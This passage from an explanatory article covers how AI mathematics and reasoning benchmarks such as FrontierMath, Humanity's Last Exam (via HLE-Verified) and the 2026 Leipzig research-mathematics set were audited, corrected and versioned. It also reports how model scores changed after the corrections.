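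A Google system that Digital Applied calls the AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to about 76%, while its lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from about 13 percentage points to three. The earlier comparison was unfair because the Google system had run without the computing limits that applied to the other models.

The revision also changes how to interpret the October 2025 calculation. If 43% of the 290 private problems were faulty, that is about 124 problems, almost exactly the number that no model had solved. The two groups were probably not identical. If they were, models would already have solved all but one of the sound problems, yet even Claude Fable 5 failed 13% of the corrected ones. Models can also sometimes give the intended answer despite an error in the wording. But errors probably account for much of what had looked like a limit on the models' ability.

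### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released *HLE-Verified*, for which they rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They judged each question's problem statement, answer and rationale separately.

In the first stage, outside experts marked each part as valid or not and added notes. Several AI models tried each question eight times, and another model compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's reviewers then weighed the experts' judgments and the models' results. They accepted a question unchanged only if its statement and answer both seemed correct and they saw no serious ambiguity.

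In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable. Each team corrected the statement first, then the solution, then the answer. AI models could suggest further repairs. Alibaba's reviewers chose or combined the proposals, making as few changes as possible, and rejected any repair that altered what the question was meant to test.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
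|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The researchers kept the uncertain questions and labelled each with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. They tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers more objectively. Among the questions that were not accepted as written, about three quarters of the rationales in engineering, the humanities and social sciences were marked uncertain.

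Physics had a similar problem, as reviewers marked 67% of its rationales uncertain and only 11% invalid. This helps explain why *HLE-Verified* reported few defects in physics while Ansari and colleagues removed 43% of the physics questions. Many of the doubtful questions may have ended up in the uncertain group, which the defect count excludes.

A question could be revised even if its answer was correct. Ten of the 19 types of defect the researchers recorded concern only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. Others are faults in notation, which made up 95% of the defects in computer science problem statements.

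The scores give a rough idea of how many revisions mattered. The researchers tested models on the text-only questions and reported separate scores for questions with a revised statement or answer, excluding those where only the rationale had changed. Each score is the average of five attempts.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised statement or answer, original | Revised statement or answer, corrected |
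|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained between 7 and 10 percentage points overall, and all of them gained between 30 and 40 points (after rounding) on the questions with a revised statement or answer. For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on those questions, so they make up about 26% of the text-only set if scores on the other questions stayed the same. All revised questions, including those where only the rationale changed, make up 46% of the benchmark. If text-only questions are typical, about four in ten revisions changed only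 the rationale.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions whose statement and answer did not change, compared with 52.5% on the repaired ones. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures are 24% and 43%. Oddly, the models score higher on the repaired questions, and the gap is especially large for weaker models.

Model screening during collection could explain why models score higher on the corrected questions than on the unchanged ones. An easy question with a wrong key could pass the screening because the models' correct answers were marked wrong. Once the key is corrected, the question is easy again. The uncertain questions also lower the scores on the unchanged part, because some of their keys are probably wrong. Another possible explanation is that some of the new keys are wrong in the same way as the models' answers. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which of these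 explanations apply.

One of the published repairs was to a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the target would accept a proposal if the same model played both roles. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently depending on whether they process words one at a time or in batches. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical result, and said the writer had confused theory with a detail of the hardware.

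The reviewers may be right, but an engineer who has run this test might have meant to ask what happens on a real chip. The textbook answer is also the one a model would most likely give. *HLE-Verified* describes no step at which the original writers could respond, so nobody asked this writer what the question meant.

A correction to a mathematics question is easier to trust. One question required a formula in *n* for the dimension of a certain space. The reviewers calculated the dimension for small values of *n*, found that the original formula gave different values, and replaced it with *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Anyone with the right training can repeat that calculation without relying on the models' answers.

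### When a model confidently disagrees with the key

Both revisions used disagreement between models and answer keys to find errors. How well this works depends on the model. If, for example, 150 of 1,000 keys are wrong, a strong model might confidently disagree with 70% of the wrong keys and 4% of the correct ones. It would flag 105 wrong keys and 34 correct ones, so about three quarters of its flags would be valid. A weak model that is often confidently mistaken might flag 90 wrong keys and 425 correct ones. Only 17% of its flags would be valid, hardly better than the 15% expected from choosing questions at random.

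Nobody could have audited FrontierMath this way at the start, partly because models' answers differed from nearly every answer in the key, whether that answer was right or wrong. In November 2024, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

The signal is stronger when several models give the same hard-to-guess answer. On FrontierMath's misworded public problem, for example, Epoch AI says several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written. Models are very unlikely to agree on a 12-digit number by chance, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement on a four-option question.

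A model's confidence can also help to find faulty wording. *HLE-Verified* found that models' average stated confidence rose by between 2 and 11 points on a 100-point scale after questions with faulty statements were repaired. Unclear questions seem to make models less sure of their answers. When a question is clear but its answer key is wrong, models stay confident and are marked wrong. An auditor who checks only questions where models confidently disagree with the key may therefore miss ambiguous ones.

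On the questions with a revised statement or answer, the models' confidence also matched their accuracy better after the corrections. *HLE-Verified*'s measure of the mismatch fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 and from 83 to 47 for Grok 4.1 Fast. This would happen if the old keys had been wrong and the models right. But it is weak evidence for the new keys, because changing a key to match a confident model's answer would also reduce the mismatch, even if the model was mistaken.

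### How to keep keys from drifting towards the models

If reviewers find that the strong model in the example is right three times out of four, they may start accepting its answer whenever they are unsure. If they accepted it every time, and it was right about all 105 faulty questions, they would correct those keys but replace 34 correct keys with wrong ones. The benchmark would still be more accurate overall, with 79 wrong keys instead of 150.

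The dataset would also be less fair, because the model would now get marks for its own mistakes on 34 questions, adding 3.4 percentage points to its score. Another model that had answered all 34 correctly would lose 3.4 points, so the gap between them would shift by 6.8 points. A later audit that used the same model would find nothing wrong with those questions.

Blind adjudication reduces this risk. An expert solves the question without seeing the key or the model's answer, and someone else then compares the three answers. If solving the question from scratch would take too long, the organiser can show the expert the benchmark's solution and the model's, unlabelled and in random order, and ask for the first wrong step in either. The organiser should rewrite both in the same style, since an expert may recognise a model's prose.

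The final reviewers for *HLE-Verified* weighed the models' results alongside the experts' judgements, so they were not blind. However, they had rules against deferring to the models. They did not count agreement among models as proof that an answer was correct, and they could send a question back to experts when several strong models all failed it. The AI models that proposed repairs were also instructed to leave the answer empty if they were uncertain.

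The question's writer should also have a chance to reply, but the organiser needs someone else to judge the reply because writers have a reputation to protect. A specific objection, such as a step in the solution that seems to fail, is more useful to send than a general claim that the answer key is wrong, which the writer can answer by repeating the original solution.

Organisers also need to check some questions on which the models agree with the key. In the example, the strong model leaves 861 questions unflagged, and 45 of them, about 5%, have wrong keys. A random sample of 100 unflagged questions would contain about five wrong keys. If experts found none in such a sample, the organiser could be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged questions was below about 3%, assuming the experts missed nothing. The outside experts for *HLE-Verified* examined all 2,500 questions, so their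 review included this check. Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions that a model had failed, so they could not have found wrong keys that the model agreed with.

A review by a company that also builds models needs the most care. Alibaba makes Qwen3-Max, which is in the table of scores. The model gained 8.2 points from the corrections, about as much as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok, so the overall results don't suggest that the revision favoured it.

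### Version numbers and old scores

Every correction makes old and new scores harder to compare, so a score needs to include the dataset's version number. GPT-5.5's 35% and 72.5% are both scores on "FrontierMath Tier 4", and a reader who saw only the two numbers would wrongly think the model had improved greatly.

FrontierMath's version numbers also record changes in how the test is run. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly hitting it, and called the result version 1.1.0. The problems stayed the same, but such a change can affect scores. In an earlier trial by Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 25% with the old limit and 29% with the new one, although some of that difference could be chance. After the change, Epoch AI reran only some recent, high-scoring models.

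How much work it takes to update old scores depends on what was wrong:

| Change | What testers have to do |
|---|---|
| Question removed | Recalculate the score without it |
| Answer key or grading program corrected | Grade the stored answers again |
| Problem statement corrected | Run the models again on the new wording |

Epoch AI rescored models after fixing two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had been right. The other was misworded, so Epoch gave the reworded problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points of the Tier 4 score.

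The 10% threshold saved money, and a model that had solved fewer than five of the 48 problems was unlikely to solve this one. But under this rule, weaker models' scores could only stay the same or fall. Such a rule could affect scores much more when 135 problems are corrected, as in version 2. Developers also withdraw old models, which testers then can't rerun. A long-term chart then either ends at the revision or combines scores from two different versions of the test.

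To compare old and new models on identical questions, evaluators can publish results on the questions that no revision has changed, alongside the corrected total. For FrontierMath, that would be 203 of the original 350 problems, though these may be easier or harder than the others.

Phan and colleagues kept the old results for Humanity's Last Exam in a separate "Legacy" section and renamed the earlier dataset "HLE-preview". By February 2026 they had also posted ten versions of their paper, so its figures can differ from one version to another.

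After FutureHouse's audit, Phan and colleagues also launched HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the benchmark that they update regularly in response to feedback. This lets them correct errors without changing the fixed set of 2,500 questions. But the known errors remain in the fixed set, and *HLE-Verified* still started from that set in 2026. Scores on HLE-Rolling are comparable only if the models answered the same edition, so testers have to report the edition's date and organisers have to keep old editions available.

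## A complete example: 100 research mathematics questions built in 2026

In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote, screened, checked and corrected a small benchmark in about two months. They also published an unusually full record of what went wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) lists all 100 questions, the rules for writing them and the corrections, with model results from May to September.

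### People and terms

Three mathematicians, Veronica Calvo Cortes, Christian Stump and Bernd Sturmfels, planned the project at a meeting in March. They invited colleagues to a workshop in Leipzig from 11 to 13 May. The invitation, on the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences' web page *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, offered up to 15 external participants full funding and training in how to use AI in their own research. Thirty-five people came, and another 14 contributed from elsewhere.

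Contributors weren't paid for their questions. The institute covered external participants' travel and accommodation and the cost of running the models, and the paper names every contributor. Contributors therefore had no financial reason to submit a question they hadn't checked, though they still wanted to beat the models. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project that offered most of its contributors between $36 and $3,623 per accepted question and also bought questions in bulk from ScienceBench, the online platform that the Leipzig group used.

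The workshop focused on nonlinear algebra and related subjects. Of the 100 questions, 36 involve algebraic geometry and 22 algebraic combinatorics, but only one involves probability theory, so the benchmark is a poor sample of mathematics as a whole. The narrow focus also meant that many participants could follow each other's questions, which is rare when an organiser collects questions from every field.

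### The writing rules

Each question needed a single, well-defined answer, such as a number, a polynomial or a formula, that a reader could not realistically guess in several tries. Writers could use software to find the answer, but the difficulty couldn't come from computation alone. The questions also couldn't be hard merely because models misread a symbol or had never seen the source material, so a solution could not depend on unpublished work. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems* (2026), the questions were at least as complex as those in doctoral dissertations, and no journal had explicitly published the answers.

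The ban on unpublished work frustrated many contributors, who would have preferred to ask about their current research. Stump and colleagues also found that several answers came from a very small set of possibilities.

The rules were meant to prevent models from failing because of how they read a word, but this may have happened with Question 94. It asks for the largest number of vertices that a flat slice through an octahedron can have. A slice has at most one side per face, so the answer must be between three and eight. For a regular octahedron, which has eight triangular faces, the answer is six. No model matched the answer key in the first round or in 60 further attempts, so the key is probably eight. Eight is correct if "octahedron" means any solid with eight faces, since a tilted cut through a hexagonal prism can have eight sides.

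The rule about computation is harder to judge from a question's wording. Question 96 asks for a sum over all prime numbers, accurate to five decimal places. For each prime, the solver reads its decimal digits as a number in base 11 and adds one divided by that number. A short program can't add up enough terms, although the wording suggests it could, because the sum converges so slowly that primes with 90 digits still affect the answer, and no computer can list them all. The solver has to estimate how many large primes there are and how their digits are distributed.

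### From draft to accepted question

A contributor first entered a question and its answer on ScienceBench. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the draft against the guidelines, and then five models tried to solve it without seeing the answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the five responses with the contributor's answer. The contributor could continue only if at most three of the five models had solved the question.

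This limit was much looser than the screen used for Humanity's Last Exam. On the 100 final questions, the five models gave 88 correct answers in total, spread over 59 questions, so at least one model agreed with the answer key on most questions.

Once a question passed the screen, its contributor had to supply a worked solution and references, which neither the models nor the other contributors saw. These were meant to make the contributor go through the argument carefully, which in several cases exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. This check doesn't need a second expert, but it can't catch an error that the contributor repeats.

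Many contributors also changed their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' responses, even when the draft had already passed. Stump and colleagues say in the first version of their paper, from June, that several did so to make their questions harder. Contributors could also look for the models' weaknesses in a chat system, and 39 used it.

### Three audits and their corrections

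The first audit was an open review. Every contributor could read all the questions alongside the models' full responses, comment on them and try to solve the questions. On the last day of the workshop, participants solved and reviewed each other's submissions. The discussions led to corrections of both minor and major errors, but Stump and colleagues don't report how many.

After the workshop, an AI model reviewed each submission for typos, missing conditions and faulty reasoning. It flagged 16 potential mathematical issues, and the organisers emailed the writers. As a result, writers revised 12 question statements, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three questions.

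Further model runs then led writers to change four more answers. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The fourth matched neither the original answer nor the model's, which suggests that the writer reworked the problem instead of deferring to the model. The three matching changes may account for up to three points of GPT-5.5 Pro's final score of 88. In the last audit, writers rechecked the questions that no model had solved by early June.

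If nothing replaced the three removed questions, the collection had 103 before the AI review, and the recorded corrections affected up to 19 of them (18%), compared with 42% in the FrontierMath revision. Only seven of the 103, about 7%, were removed or had their answers changed. The rate was similar in *Soohak*, where two reviewers compared models' solutions with the writers' own and corrected 87 items, equal to about 8% of the 1,141 in the finished collection.

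### Model results in four stages

The data company Surge AI ran some of the later tests for the organisers. The table shows how many questions the best model solved at least once, and its average success rate per attempt.

| Stage | Models | Attempts per question | Web search and code | Solved by the best model | Average per attempt | Never solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May) | Five, plus their predecessors | 1 | Off | 44 | 44% | 41 |
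| 2 (May) | Three of the five | 20 | Not reported | 75 | 52% | 16 |
| 3 (June) | Two that reason for longer | 3 | On for GPT-5.5 Pro | 88 | 79% | 2 |
| 4 (September) | Seven newer models, two also in Pro mode | 1 | On for most | 91 | 91% | 1 |

GPT-5.5 was best in the first two stages and GPT-5.5 Pro in the third. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tied in the fourth.

The rise from 44 to 91 reflects better models, more attempts and better tools. The increase from 44 to 75 came from a single model, GPT-5.5, which solved 27 questions in all 20 attempts, 48 in some and 25 in none. Counting the questions a model solves at least once can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more questions at least once than Gemini 3.1 Pro (44 against 40), but a smaller share of its attempts were correct (15% against 20%).

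GPT-5.5's average of 52% in Stage 2 is also higher than its 44% in Stage 1. Judging by how much its answers varied, a single run should usually land within about five questions of the average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini and Claude also improved slightly. The settings may have differed, but Stage 1 was also used to screen the questions, and some of the failures there were probably bad luck, as on Humanity's Last Exam.

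The screen also makes progress since the previous generation of models look smaller. Those earlier models attempted every question, and Stump and colleagues reported in June that GPT-5.4 solved 28. GPT-5.5, released five weeks after GPT-5.4, solved 44, even though contributors had used it to reject easy drafts.

In early trials, models with code execution tried brute-force calculations, ran out of time and did worse than they did without it, so the organisers turned it off for the first stage. By September, the newer models were much better at combining code with reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with code execution and 68 without it. The run without code also used a slightly lower effort setting, and the model often used its whole budget on repeated web searches, leaving 16 questions unanswered.

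Comparisons within a stage also need care. In the first stage, GPT-5.5 ran at its highest effort setting, while Gemini and Claude ran at lower ones because they timed out too often. In the third stage, the organisers reran GPT-5.5 Pro whenever it produced no answer but did not rerun Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, so 50 of Gemini's 300 attempts were left blank.

Newer models did not solve every question that older models had solved. In September, there were four questions that no model solved, but weaker models had solved two of them in May with 20 attempts each.

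### What blind answering would have added

Open review suited the workshop because a participant confused by a question could ask its writer across the table, and the writer could fix it the same day. But participants chose which questions to review, and their reviews were not blind. Stump and colleagues don't report how many questions a second mathematician solved, so the project has no expert agreement rate like the one from GPQA's blind validation.

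A blind solver would probably have found question 98 ambiguous. It asks for the ratio of the surface area of a *d*-dimensional ℓ*p* ball to its volume, "in terms of *d*". In two dimensions, the ℓ*p* ball of radius 1 is a disc when *p* is 2, with circumference 2π and area π, so the ratio is 2. When *p* is 1, it is a square with perimeter 4√2 and area 2, so the ratio is about 2.83. The ratio depends on *p*, which the question doesn't specify. If surface area instead means the rate at which the volume grows with the radius, the ratio at radius 1 is *d* for every *p*, and the writer may have intended this. The wording was still there in the October version, after all three audits.

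For *Soohak*, Son and colleagues collected 99 faulty questions like this one, and they mark a model correct only if it identifies the flaw.

*Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter process for research mathematics problems. Two experts who hadn't seen the writer's solution each had to solve every problem from scratch. The organisers revised or excluded any problem that failed this check. The process takes a lot of expert time. An expert estimated that one sample problem would take 40 to 50 hours, and the benchmark has only 25 problems.

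Answering all the Leipzig questions blind would have taken too much of the workshop's time. If a specialist needed one day per question, a single blind answer to each would have taken 100 of the 35 participants' 105 person-days. They could have focused on the 41 questions that no model solved in the first stage, because wrong answer keys are concentrated there after model screening. That would have taken about two fifths of their time.

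Later model runs partly made up for the missing check. By September, at least one model had matched the key on 99 of the 100 questions. A match is strong evidence that the key is right on question 91, which asks for the first ten and last ten digits of a huge number, but much weaker evidence on the octahedron question. On the three questions where the writers adopted GPT-5.5 Pro's answer, that model's match is not independent confirmation of the new key.

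### How quickly the difficulty wore off

In a Hacker News thread from June 2026, Stump wrote that he had expected 20 to 40 questions to remain unsolved by any publicly available model. Three weeks after the workshop, only two did. He estimated that a doctoral student in exactly the right area would need days to weeks to solve one question, but added that the solution would not produce a new research paper.

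Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research no longer test the best models well, though they still separate weaker ones. Some *Soohak* contributors had noticed the same trend. One said that in an earlier 2025 project, a single specialised paper could sometimes provide a hard problem. As models got better at finding and using papers, writers increasingly had to combine ideas from several.

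The September scores may also overstate the models' ability. The questions, though not the answers, had been public since June, before any of the September models came out. Some of the papers the questions were based on had also appeared since June. Stump and colleagues therefore present the project's outcome as results with dates attached, not as a single score.

Blind checking and secrecy don't keep a benchmark hard for long either. All models scored below 10% on Riemann-Bench in April 2026, but by October its leaderboard, Surge AI's *Riemann-bench*, showed GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.4%. Part of that rise must come from changes in the problems or the testing, because the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 6% to 33.6%. But on the October leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol also scores almost 33 points higher than GPT-5.4 (41.6%), which OpenAI released less than four months earlier.
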